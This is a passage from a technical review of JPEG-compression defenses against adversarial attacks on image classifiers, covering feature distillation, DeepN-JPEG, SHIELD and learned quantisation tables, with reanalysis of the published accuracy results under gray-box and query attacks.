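| **v=2** | 20 / 14 / 3 | 20 / 13 / 3 | 20 / 16 / 3 | 30 / 24 / 5 | 30 / 40 / 8 | 30 / 57 / 11 | 30 / 69 / 14 | 30 / 56 / 11 |
| **v=3** | 20 / 14 / 3 | 20 / 17 / 3 | 30 / 22 / 4 | 30 / 29 / 6 | 30 / 51 / 10 | 30 / 87 / 17 | 30 / 80 / 16 | 30 / 62 / 12 |
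| **v=4** | 20 / 18 / 4 | 30 / 22 / 4 | 30 / 37 / 7 | 30 / 56 / 11 | 30 / 68 / 14 | 30 / 109 / 22 | 30 / 103 / 21 | 30 / 77 / 15 |
| **v=5** | 30 / 24 / 5 | 30 / 35 / 7 | 30 / 55 / 11 | 30 / 64 / 13 | 30 / 81 / 16 | 30 / 104 / 21 | 30 / 113 / 23 | 30 / 92 / 18 |
| **v=6** | 30 / 49 / 10 | 30 / 64 / 13 | 30 / 78 / 16 | 30 / 87 / 17 | 30 / 103 / 21 | 30 / 121 / 24 | 30 / 120 / 24 | 30 / 101 / 20 |
| **v=7** | 30 / 72 / 14 | 30 / 92 / 18 | 30 / 95 / 19 | 30 / 98 / 20 | 30 / 112 / 22 | 30 / 100 / 20 | 30 / 103 / 21 | 30 / 99 / 20 |

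Feature distillation uses a coarser quantisation step than QF 50 in 20 bands and a finer one in the other 44. The coarser bands are all at low to lower-middle frequencies, and every band with $u + v \ge 7$ is finer. Replacing (4, 0) and (0, 4) with (3, 2) and (2, 3) in the accuracy-sensitive band would change the counts to 19 coarser and 45 finer, so the comparison hardly depends on the uncertain part of the ranking.

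Feature distillation uses larger quantisation steps than standard JPEG at QF 90 in all 64 bands. The gap is widest at low frequencies, where its steps are 4 to 10 times as large, compared with 1.25 to 7.5 times in the malicious-defense band.

The supplement's quality scores for three test images give a rough measure of overall strength. The scores for Liu and colleagues' table were close to those for standard JPEG at QF 75. Feature distillation's squared error, calculated from these scores, was 14% higher on one image, 20% higher on another and 10% lower on the third. The standard luminance table at QF 75 has smaller steps than theirs in 34 bands, mostly at low and middle frequencies, larger steps in 29 high-frequency bands, and the same step in one. Feature distillation therefore causes a similar total error but places more of it at low frequencies. The image on which feature distillation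 had the lower error also had the lowest scores under standard JPEG, possibly because it contains more fine texture.

The comparison changes if the defender uses the same two steps for the colour channels, as the unofficial implementation does. The standard colour table at QF 50 is so coarse that feature distillation uses a smaller step in 61 of the 64 bands, all except the block average and its two nearest neighbours.

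### In what sense the table keeps high frequencies

Liu and colleagues justify their redesign by arguing that CNNs learn "comprehensive features, especially high frequency ones", which heavily compressed images no longer contain. Their evidence is that a MobileNet trained on images at QF 100 lost about 8% of its accuracy when tested at QF 50. However, lowering the QF makes every band coarser. At QF 50, the steps for the 15 lowest bands are between 10 and 24, so the network also receives less precise low-frequency content. Attributing the loss to fine detail would require an experiment that coarsened only the high bands.

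*Feature Distillation*, however, started from a table that was equally coarse in every band and recovered clean accuracy by refining *n* = 15 bands, which were probably almost all at low frequencies. If so, MobileNet needed precise low-frequency coefficients most and tolerated a much larger step at high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues similarly found that deleting the highest frequencies barely affects ImageNet accuracy, while deleting the lowest ones reduces it greatly.

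Most of the bands that feature distillation quantises finely are low-frequency ones, and the coarsely quantised group includes all the highest. With natural images, the table therefore probably preserves low frequencies better than high ones. Mahmood, Gurevin, van Dijk and colleagues (2020) describe the opposite in *Beware the Black-Box*. They correctly report that the design uses a smaller step for accuracy-sensitive frequencies, but write that it preserves clean accuracy "by maintaining high frequency components" and removes adversarial noise by reducing the others.

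In their appendix on feature distillation, A.8, Mahmood and colleagues also reverse the facts about human vision. They write that people are more sensitive to high frequencies than to low ones, and that standard JPEG therefore compresses low frequencies more. This contradicts their main text, where they write that standard JPEG preserves low frequencies. These errors are in the explanation of the method and do not by themselves invalidate the experiments, for which they re-tuned the two steps to 40 and 70.

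Feature distillation keeps high frequencies only in comparison with a standard table that is similarly coarse at low frequencies. Standard JPEG needs a QF of about 38 to raise the average step in the 15 lowest bands to about 20. Its largest step is then 159, which rounds any coefficient with a magnitude below about 80 to zero, whereas feature distillation's step of 30 does this only to those below 15.

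This saves the most detail in images with strong texture and almost none in images with little fine detail. Under the Laplace model, a step of 30 preserves 52% of the energy in a high-frequency band with σ = 10, while a step of 100, typical of the highest bands at QF 50, preserves about 1%. With σ = 3, as might occur in a smooth photograph, even a step of 30 preserves only about 1%.

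## Fitting the quantisation table and the classifier to each other

Feature distillation ranks the frequency bands by image statistics alone and, in most of its tests, leaves the classifier unchanged. To lose less clean accuracy, a defender can tune the quantisation table to the network or retrain the network on compressed images. However, most research on tuned tables aims at smaller files or higher clean accuracy, and a table tuned for those goals may still be a poor defense.

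### Tables designed for compression

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepN-JPEG*, wanted to shrink image files without lowering a network's accuracy. Several of them also worked on feature distillation, and both methods rank bands by the standard deviation σ of their DCT coefficients. For DeepN-JPEG they measured σ on ImageNet pictures sampled from every class and converted it into a quantisation step with three straight lines:

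$$Q = \begin{cases} 255 - 9.75\,\sigma & \text{if } \sigma \le 20 \\ 80 - \sigma & \text{if } 20 < \sigma \le 60 \\ 240 - 3\,\sigma & \text{if } \sigma > 60, \end{cases}$$

with a minimum step of 5. The formula gives these steps:

| σ of the band | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation step | 206 | 158 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The third line does not meet the second, so the quantisation step jumps from 20 to nearly 60 just above σ = 60 before falling again. Changing the third line's constant from 240 to 200 would close the gap, so the published value may be a misprint.

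To fit the lines, they raised the steps in one group of bands at a time, kept all other steps at 1, and measured the accuracy of AlexNet, an early CNN. In the six bands with the largest σ, accuracy began to fall once the step exceeded 5. In the 36 bands with the smallest σ, AlexNet tolerated a step of 60. The final table made files about 3.5 times smaller than standard JPEG at QF 100, with similar accuracy for AlexNet and four later CNNs. Using the same step for all bands made files only 1.5 to 2 times smaller and reduced accuracy more.

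Liu and colleagues motivate DeepN-JPEG with the high-frequency hypothesis, but, like feature distillation, it gives the smallest steps mainly to low frequencies. Any band with σ below about 14 gets a step above 121, which is the largest step in the standard luminance table at QF 50. They illustrate the hypothesis with a picture of a junco that the network labels as a robin after they delete the six highest frequencies. But the network was already unsure of the label before the deletion, when it gave "junco" a confidence of only 19%. It gave "robin" 16% afterwards.

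They tested no attacks, and the table would probably be weak against them. A step of 5 satisfies the 16ε rule only for perturbation budgets up to about 0.0012, or a third of a brightness level. The low-frequency bands need fine steps for accuracy, so they would let most of a larger perturbation through.

Li, De Sa and Sampson (2020), in *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks*, searched directly for quantisation tables. They scored each candidate by the size of the compressed files and the accuracy of an unchanged ResNet-50. ImageNet pictures are already JPEG-compressed, so Li et al. downloaded large originals of similar pictures and shrank them, which removes most traces of earlier compression.

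None of 1,000 tables with 64 independent random steps beat standard JPEG. For the next set, the random numbers were sorted before filling in the table along the zig-zag path, so that the steps grew from low to high frequencies. The best of 4,000 sorted tables gave 1 to 2 points more accuracy than standard JPEG at the same file size. Among sorted tables that compressed about as much as QF 50, 48 out of 52 at least matched the standard table.

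This suggests that ResNet-50 needs precise low frequencies, but the evidence is weak because the search only considered tables sorted in that order. A thousand samples is also very few for 64 free choices. Li and colleagues later dropped the ordering and used more elaborate search methods, within limits taken from the best sorted tables. The gain over standard JPEG reached 2.5 points on the images used for tuning, but only about one point on the original ImageNet validation images, where the elaborate methods no longer did better than sorting. Li and colleagues did not test any attacks either.

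### Tables learned by gradient descent

Gradient descent can adjust all the quantisation steps at once, but it doesn't work through ordinary rounding because the derivative is zero almost everywhere. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) therefore uses a differentiable version of JPEG to optimise the table.

Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, use a soft quantiser. Instead of the nearest multiple of the step $Q$, it returns a weighted average of the multiples, with the largest weights on those nearest to the coefficient $S$:

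$$R(S) = \frac{\sum_i iQ\, e^{-\alpha (S - iQ)^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha (S - iQ)^2}}.$$

A larger α brings the result closer to ordinary rounding. With $Q = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$, a coefficient of 0.3 becomes about 0.12 instead of 0. Since the output changes smoothly with $Q$, training can adjust the 64 brightness steps and 64 colour steps together with the network's weights. Training minimises only the loss on clean images, with no term for file size or attacks.

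Training adjusts each band's quantisation step from a starting value that depends on the dataset. For the smaller datasets, each step is initially inversely proportional to the loss's sensitivity to its band. Maiya and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive at high frequencies. If the CIFAR-100 networks here are similar, their high bands start with the smallest steps, as the high-frequency hypothesis would suggest. For ImageNet, each step starts at one sixteenth of the average size of its band's coefficients. This gives the low bands the largest steps, the opposite of DeepN-JPEG, although all the steps are small relative to the coefficients.

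| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, learned table |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-18, CUB-200 (bird species) | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| DenseNet-121, Flowers | 51.3% | 72.2% |

The gain on ImageNet is tiny. The 21-point gain on Flowers is the largest in the paper, but the ordinary network there was weak, and evening out the images' brightness distribution also raised its accuracy by 10 points. It is also unclear whether quantisation itself helps. Salamah and colleagues tried three other ways of training the quantisation steps through the rounding, and these lowered accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons. They attribute their method's gains partly to the nonlinearity added by the soft quantiser, which the network still uses after training. Ordinary JPEG files saved with the learned steps might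 therefore not give the same benefit.

The learned tables also improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, by up to 15 points for FGSM and up to 6 points for PGD, at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The smaller gain under PGD suggests that the new layer works partly by making a single gradient step less reliable. The PGD attack also used only five iterations, which is few.

*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, from 2026, applies a similar quantiser to compression. It keeps the network fixed and minimises

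$$\text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{estimated file size},$$

where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller file. At the same file size, the learned tables raised accuracy by up to 11.6 points over standard JPEG. One set of tables also served several different networks about as well as tables tuned for each. This objective contains no attacked images, so the 11.6 points are a gain in compression and not in robustness.

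The paper also criticises tables based on a network's sensitivity to each band. They rely on the approximation that the loss changes in proportion to the rounding error, which becomes inaccurate when the steps are large. This matters more for defense, which needs large steps, than for mild compression.

### A table tuned on attacked images

Zhang and Gao used attacked images as well as clean ones to choose their table. For each band, they divided the standard deviation of the perturbation's coefficients by that of the clean images' coefficients. Bands with a low ratio, where the picture is strong relative to the perturbation, should get the smaller quantisation step. If the perturbation is equally strong in all bands, this ratio ranks them in the same order as feature distillation does.

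They then simplified the ranking to a diagonal cut across the table. The 16ε rule sets a step of 16 for bands on the low-frequency side of the cut. To choose the cut and the step for the remaining bands, they tried each diagonal with steps from 1 to about 120, measuring accuracy on 1,000 clean and 200 attacked images. Among the combinations that lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%, they kept the one with the highest accuracy on attacked images. It used a step of 50 for the remaining bands.

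This table is finer at low frequencies and coarser at high ones than feature distillation's, which uses steps of 20 and 30. The choice of colour channels matters, as it does with uniform steps. On Inception-v4, another CNN, applying the new table to JPEG's brightness and colour channels sharply reduced clean accuracy. Applying it directly to red, green and blue gave higher clean accuracy than standard JPEG and better protection against every attack tested except FGSM. A defender therefore can't get the same result by saving ordinary JPEG files with this table.

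DeepN-JPEG, the sorted search, and Zhang and Gao's table all use their finest steps mainly at low frequencies. Each design favoured that outcome from the start, so these are not three independent findings. Still, all three preserved ImageNet accuracy at least as well as the standard tables they were compared with, which would be surprising if these networks relied mainly on fine detail. Of these methods, only the sensitivity rule could readily give the finest steps to high frequencies, and the evidence that networks are sensitive to high frequencies comes from CIFAR-10.

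### Training on compressed images

A network trained on compressed images can tolerate coarser quantisation steps, but training at one quality does not prepare it for all others. Liu and colleagues found that AlexNet lost about 9% of its accuracy when trained at QF 100 and tested at QF 20, and about 5% when trained at QF 20 and tested at QF 100. Training on mixed qualities does not reliably solve this problem. When Salamah and colleagues compressed each training picture with a random QF, clean accuracy fell in 16 of 24 comparisons on four small datasets.

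Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *Shield*, instead trained a separate network for each quality. Their defense, SHIELD, has three parts:

1. The defender retrains ResNet-50 separately on images at QF 20, 40, 60 and 80.
2. For each 8×8 block of an incoming image, the defender picks one of these four qualities at random and compresses the block with it.
3. The four networks classify the result and take a majority vote.

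The random choice should make it harder for an attacker to predict the compression. The table below gives accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM and BIM use a budget of 4/255, and the attacker computes every perturbation for the original ResNet-50 without accounting for the defense.

| Defense | No attack | CW2 | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
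| JPEG at QF 80, original network | 74.2% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| JPEG at QF 50, original network | 72.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| JPEG at QF 20, original network | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

SHIELD has about the same clean accuracy as plain JPEG at QF 50, so comparing these two rows is the most direct way to see what SHIELD's additions contribute. The additions make no difference against CW2 and DeepFool, because even mild compression disrupts the small perturbations these attacks use. They add 4 points against BIM and 9 against FGSM. Retraining thus allows stronger compression for the same loss of clean accuracy, but SHIELD's clean accuracy is still 3.5 points lower than with no defense.

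The random blocks seem to contribute little to this. Das and colleagues also tested eight retrained networks without any random choice; each classified the whole image at its own JPEG quality. Together they reached 73.5% accuracy on clean images and 59.9% under FGSM, slightly better than SHIELD on both, but with twice as many networks. On an Inception-v4 that had not been retrained, random blocks lowered clean accuracy from 80.2% to 75.9%, while JPEG at QF 100 lowered it only to 79.1%. On FGSM examples made for ResNet-50, accuracy was 70.0% with random blocks and 71.0% with the best single quality.

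Zhang and Gao combined their table with what they call noisy training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they make a compressed copy $x_q$, add Gaussian noise to it, and minimise

$$0.9\,L(x, y) + 0.1\,L(x_q, y).$$

The noise stands in for adversarial perturbations, which take much longer to compute. Training starts with an ordinary network, which is fine-tuned at JPEG quality 90. The resulting network is then fine-tuned at quality 80, and so on down to 30. The final defense averages the confidence scores of the original network and the four fine-tuned at qualities 90, 70, 50 and 30. The results below are for ResNet-50. The perturbations were computed for the original network, with a budget of 4/255 for FGSM and BIM.

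| Defense | No attack | CW2 | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 14.4% |
| JPEG at QF 75, original network | 60.5% | 60.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 29.4% |
| New table, noisy training, five networks | 66.5% | 65.4% | 67.1% | 64.8% | 43.1% |

Unlike SHIELD, this defense slightly raises clean accuracy. However, we can't tell from the comparison how much the new table contributes, because plain JPEG was used with one network that wasn't retrained, while the new defense used five networks, four of them retrained. Accuracy is also higher under DeepFool than without an attack, and it reaches 68.0% under BIM at the smaller budget of 2/255. An attack should not improve accuracy, so the columns may come from different samples of images.

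Both sets of results also overstate how much retraining helps against an attacker who has the defender's networks. The attacker had only the original weights, but all of SHIELD's networks and four of Zhang and Gao's five had new weights. Part of the gain may therefore come from perturbations transferring imperfectly to the new weights, which could happen with any retraining.

Zhang and Gao also compared noisy training with fast adversarial training, which uses FGSM examples, under a PGD attack.

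| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.5% |
| Noisy training, 28 epochs | 2/255 | 63.1% | 42.2% |
| Fast adversarial training | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.3% |
| Noisy training, 28 epochs | 4/255 | 63.0% | 30.9% |

If these results hold, noisy training gives similar robustness with a much smaller drop in clean accuracy. That would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples and with 90% of the loss weight on ordinary images. The paper does not make clear whether PGD accounted for the compression, so the result needs independent confirmation.

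They also argue that an attacker would struggle to find one smooth approximation of five different compressions. Using several networks and JPEG qualities gave SHIELD little protection of this kind. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) averaged over all the networks and qualities to compute a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, and SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 images correctly.

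## Accuracy when the attacker does not compute through the defense

Most accuracy figures for JPEG defenses were measured against gray-box, transfer or query attackers, none of whom computes gradients through the compression. These figures are optimistic, because an attacker who has the weights and also computes gradients through the compression can do at least as well.

### Plain JPEG

*A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) reported one of the early tests. According to Liu and colleagues, JPEG reversed only small perturbations, for reasons that remained uncertain. Das also found that compression gave partial protection on CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, making FGSM and DeepFool succeed less often.

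*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG with two more elaborate ways of cleaning an image. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches in a database of other images. Total variance minimisation (TVM) drops some of the pixels and reconstructs a smoother image from the rest. According to Liu and colleagues, both methods protected the classifier better than JPEG.

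Liu and colleagues also ran FGSM attacks in the MobileNet test where QF 50 reduced clean accuracy by about 8 points. QF 50 gave the best protection of the four quality factors they tried, but FGSM still succeeded on 62% of the images. If that rate covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, accuracy on those images fell to 38%.

How much clean accuracy JPEG compression removes depends on the network. In the SHIELD experiments, JPEG at QF 50 lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 by only 3 points, so MobileNet's loss of 8 points may partly reflect its small size.

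### Feature distillation on ImageNet

For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues attacked MobileNet with six methods in the gray-box setting. The table below shows accuracy on the 100 attacked images, with accuracy on the 1,000 clean images in the last column. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels.

| Defense | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW2 | CW0 | CW∞ | Average | Clean |
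|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 69.5% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 2% | 0% | 21% | 68% | 7% | 33% | 21.8% | 69.4% |
| JPEG at QF 90 | 5% | 9% | 9% | 68% | 5% | 32% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| Quilting | 48% | 61% | 47% | 50% | 48% | 49% | 50.5% | 63.5% |
| TVM | 33% | 42% | 68% | 77% | 49% | 90% | 59.8% | 60.0% |
| Feature distillation, one pass | 13% | 35% | 63% | 86% | 61% | 78% | 56.0% | 68.5% |
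| Feature distillation, two passes | 92% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 58% | 99% | 91.0% | 68.5% |

One pass of feature distillation raises average accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 56% and lowers clean accuracy by one point. Results vary widely by attack. It works well against the small perturbations of CW2, but MobileNet still misclassifies 87% of the FGSM images. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so its perturbation is harder to disrupt with rounding errors.

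Liu and colleagues write that their method's average is much higher than those of quilting and TVM. This is true of the two-pass version, but the one-pass version's average is about 4 points below TVM's. One-pass feature distillation has 8.5 points higher clean accuracy than TVM and is much faster, taking 0.16 seconds per image compared with 32 for quilting and 39 for TVM.

The comparison with standard JPEG is less informative than it looks because it uses QF 90, which Liu and colleagues chose for its small effect on clean accuracy. At that setting, JPEG did no better than rounding the pixels to 32 levels, and CW2 alone accounts for more than half of JPEG's average across attacks. Stronger compression protects better. At QF 50, MobileNet appears to keep 38% accuracy under FGSM, well above the 13% for one-pass feature distillation, although the two experiments may have used different perturbation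 sizes. Feature distillation's main advantage over coarse JPEG in this setting is therefore that it preserves clean accuracy.

JPEG's results also vary between studies. Under DeepFool, JPEG at QF 90 left MobileNet with 9% accuracy, while JPEG at QF 80 restored ResNet-50 almost to its clean accuracy in the SHIELD experiments. The difference in quality factor seems too small to explain this gap. The studies probably ran DeepFool with different settings, with the stronger attack pushing images further past the class boundary.

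### What the two-pass result measures

The 91% average for two passes depends on the defender compressing the picture before the attacker alters it. When the defender does so, four of the six results are 99%, which is about the highest accuracy possible. MobileNet correctly classifies 685 of the 1,000 clean images with the defense and 695 without it. If the defense corrected none of the model's errors, the model kept 98.6% of its correct answers. Accuracy on the attacked images should therefore be about 99% if the second pass removed the perturbation completely.

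CW0 is the exception, with accuracy of 58% for two passes and 61% for one, because its pixel changes are too large for these quantisation steps to remove.

But the other defenses in the table did not have the advantage of an earlier compression. A fair comparison would also apply standard JPEG both before and after the attack. Liu and colleagues do not report this, but the likely result can be estimated for FGSM with ε = 0.008, the budget in their tuning experiments. If the signs of the perturbation vary independently, its DCT coefficients are typically about 2 in size. The smallest luminance step at QF 50 is 10, so a second pass removes any change smaller than 5, which includes more than 98% of the coefficients even in the most finely quantised band.

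Standard JPEG at QF 50 would therefore probably also perform well with two passes, though with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Much of the difference between 21% and 91% comes from when the defender first compresses the image, and the table does not show how much comes from the redesigned steps.

### Uncertainty from 100 attacked images

Each attacked accuracy is a count out of 100 correctly classified images. The 95% Wilson intervals below show how much the results might have varied if Liu and colleagues had drawn a different random sample of 100.

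| Attack | One pass | 95% interval | Two passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13% | 8–21% | 92% | 85–96% |
| BIM | 35% | 26–45% | 99% | 95–100% |
| DeepFool | 63% | 53–72% | 99% | 95–100% |
| CW2 | 86% | 78–91% | 99% | 95–100% |
| CW0 | 61% | 51–70% | 58% | 48–67% |
| CW∞ | 78% | 69–85% | 99% | 95–100% |

For every attack except CW0, the benefit of a second pass is far too large to be chance. Against CW0, the second pass does 3 points worse, which could easily be chance. The averages over the six attacks are somewhat more precise than the individual results, but less precise than 600 independent tests would be, because every attack uses the same 100 pictures. The standard error of the one-pass average is between about 2 and 4 points, depending on how often the same pictures resist several attacks, so its differences from quilting (5.5 points) and TVM (3.8 points) could be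 chance.

The one-point loss of clean accuracy is also uncertain, since it is a net loss of 10 images in 1,000. If, for example, the defense made 20 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong ones right, the standard error of the difference would be about half a point, and the true loss could be from almost nothing to about 2 points.

These calculations assume a random sample, but Liu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified pictures from a set with one picture per class. If the set followed ImageNet's usual class order, those pictures came from roughly the first 145 classes, which are all animals, and the results might differ for vehicles, tools or buildings.

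### Transfer from a substitute network

Liu and colleagues ran a transfer test in which only the target network was trained on compressed images. Average accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 81% with one pass and from 91% to 99% with two.

*Feature Distillation* concludes that its method defends well in this setting, but it does not report an undefended target's accuracy on the same transferred examples. Attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner stop close to the class boundary of the network they were computed on, so their examples may not fool a network whose boundary lies elsewhere. Part of the 25-point gain with one pass could therefore have occurred without any compression, and retraining the target on compressed images probably also contributed.

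The attacker in this test could not submit images to the defended system, which Mahmood and colleagues consider a severe limitation. They tested feature distillation against an attacker who could.

### The re-test on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defenses on two datasets of small images. They used ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and VGG16 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures 28 pixels wide. Clean accuracy was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 93.6% on Fashion-MNIST. They did not retrain either network on compressed images.

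Because Liu and colleagues had chosen their quantisation steps for ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues searched for new ones. They tried ten values from 10 to 100 for each of the two steps. For each of the 100 pairs, they measured accuracy on the clean test set and on 500 FGSM images, with ε = 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST. They chose 40 for the accuracy-sensitive band and 70 for the malicious-defense band on both datasets.

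On CIFAR-10, several pairs of quantisation steps were judged a decent compromise between clean and attacked accuracy, and the one used was chosen arbitrarily. It gave 71.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.2% on FGSM images. On Fashion-MNIST, no pair did well on both measures. The chosen pair had the highest accuracy on attacked images of all 100 pairs, but that was only 9%.

These budgets are much larger than those in the ImageNet experiments. The 16ε rule would require steps above 204 for CIFAR-10 and above 612 for Fashion-MNIST, while the search stopped at 100. Even if the defender compresses the image before the attack, much of such a perturbation can survive the second pass. Suppose that the perturbation's coefficients follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ equal to ε in brightness levels. The share of the mean change that survives is then

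$$\frac{2Q}{\sigma}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\varphi\!\left(\frac{(k+\tfrac12)\,Q}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Each term covers one rounding boundary, at half a step, one and a half steps, and so on.

| Test | σ, in levels | Survives a step of 40 | Survives a step of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.05 | 12.75 | 73% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.15 | 38.25 | almost 100% | 99% |

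This calculation uses a simple model and is not a result from the paper, and real perturbations do not follow a normal distribution exactly. But it could plausibly explain why the search found a tolerable compromise on CIFAR-10 and none on Fashion-MNIST. In the model, quantisation at these steps hardly weakens the average effect of the Fashion-MNIST perturbation.

### How the attacker used queries

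Mahmood and colleagues used two kinds of attacker for their main results. Both train a small substitute CNN and compute adversarial examples on it. The first has all the original training images and their labels but no access to the defended system. The second has between 1% and 100% of the training images and replaces their labels with ones it gets by querying the defended system. The second attacker's substitute therefore learns to imitate the network and the compression together, although the attacker never computes a gradient through either.

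The query attacker also makes new training pictures:

1. Label the current pictures by querying the defended system.
2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. Move every pixel of each picture by 0.1, in a direction given by the substitute's gradient, and add the results to the set.
4. Repeat, for four rounds of training in all.

The set of pictures doubles after each round, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures uses 400,000 in the last round, each labelled by the defended system. A public service might notice that many queries, so the full-strength attack is hard to carry out in practice.

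Mahmood and colleagues then computed adversarial examples on the substitute with six methods: FGSM, BIM, MIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and EAD, a relative of Carlini–Wagner that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They report each result as the defended network's accuracy minus the undefended network's. The table below converts these differences into accuracies for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. Both attackers have all the training pictures.

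| Attack | No queries: undefended | No queries: defended | Queries: undefended | Queries: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.3% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 43.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 48.5% | 38.7% | 56.8% |
| MIM | 38.4% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| PGD | 45.5% | 46.9% | 37.4% | 56.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.3% | 67.5% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| EAD | 91.9% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 95.8% |

Against the query attacker, feature distillation raises accuracy by 13.8 points under MIM and 19.4 under PGD. Against the attacker without queries, it raises accuracy by at most 3 points and lowers it by about 25 under Carlini–Wagner and EAD. Queries are unlikely to make the attack less effective against the defense, so the lower clean accuracy probably explains the pattern.

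### How clean accuracy affects the comparison

Feature distillation lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 71.3%. When an attack is too weak to change many labels, accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy, so a defense that lowers clean accuracy appears to do harm. The Carlini–Wagner examples without queries lowered the undefended network's accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.3%. The defended network's 24.8-point deficit therefore comes mostly from the 21.5 points it had already lost on clean images.

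The results with queries do not show this deficit. Under Carlini–Wagner, the undefended network reaches 98.6%, above its clean accuracy, and the defended network reaches 96.6%, far above its clean accuracy of 71.3%. This is possible only if each system had classified most of the attacked pictures correctly before the attack. The gains of 13.8 and 19.4 points thus appear to exclude the pictures that feature distillation misclassifies without any attack.

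Multiplying each accuracy by the corresponding clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of accuracy on all pictures, assuming that pictures misclassified before the attack stay misclassified.

| Attack with queries | Undefended, all pictures | Defended, all pictures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.0% | 31.3% | 0.3 points |
| MIM | 24.0% | 28.3% | 4.3 points |
| PGD | 34.7% | 40.5% | 5.8 points |

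These small gains are similar to those against the attacker without queries. The two tests also agree after the reverse conversion. Dividing the no-query MIM results by clean accuracy gives 41% for the undefended network and 55% for the defended one, a gap of 14 points. Both tests therefore suggest that feature distillation makes correct answers harder to overturn, but that on CIFAR-10 it causes enough errors on clean images to cancel most of the benefit.

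### More training data for the attacker

Mahmood and colleagues varied the query attacker's share of the training pictures and used MIM, the most effective attack on the undefended networks.

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 45.1% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
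| 50% | 42.6% | 41.6% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 39.7% | 11.1% | 6.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of 13.8 points appears only when the attacker has all the training data. As the attacker's share of the data rises from 50% to 100%, the defended network's accuracy hardly changes, while the undefended network's falls by nearly 17 points. The gain from BaRT, a defense that applies random image transformations, jumps similarly. With one transformation per image, it rises from 2.9 points at 75% of the data to 13.9 at 100%. A single unusually successful attack on the shared undefended network would increase every defense's gain, so repeating the experiment might give a different result.

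On Fashion-MNIST, feature distillation lowers accuracy under MIM at every share of the data. With all the data, it lowers accuracy under every attack in the study, by 15.8 points for FGSM and about 4 points for BIM, MIM and PGD.

Comparing the defenses at full strength on CIFAR-10 makes it easier to judge the cost:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Gain under MIM | Gain under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distillation | −21.5 points | 13.8 points | 19.4 points |
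| BaRT, one transformation | −7.1 points | 13.9 points | 16.9 points |
| ComDefend | −4.3 points | 8.4 points | 10.2 points |
| BUZz, two networks | −7.7 points | 49.3 points | 45.1 points |

ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the image with neural networks. BUZz gives its networks differently transformed versions of the image and rejects the image if their predictions differ. BaRT with one transformation protects about as well as feature distillation and loses a third as much accuracy on clean images, although it also involves retraining the classifier. BUZz does much better than either, partly because rejecting an adversarial image counts as a successful defense.

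Mahmood and colleagues regard gains below 25 points as marginal, and seven of the nine defenses gain less than that on each dataset. They doubt that any single image transformation can provide significant protection, but suggest that JPEG may still be useful when combined with others.

### Inconsistencies in the re-test

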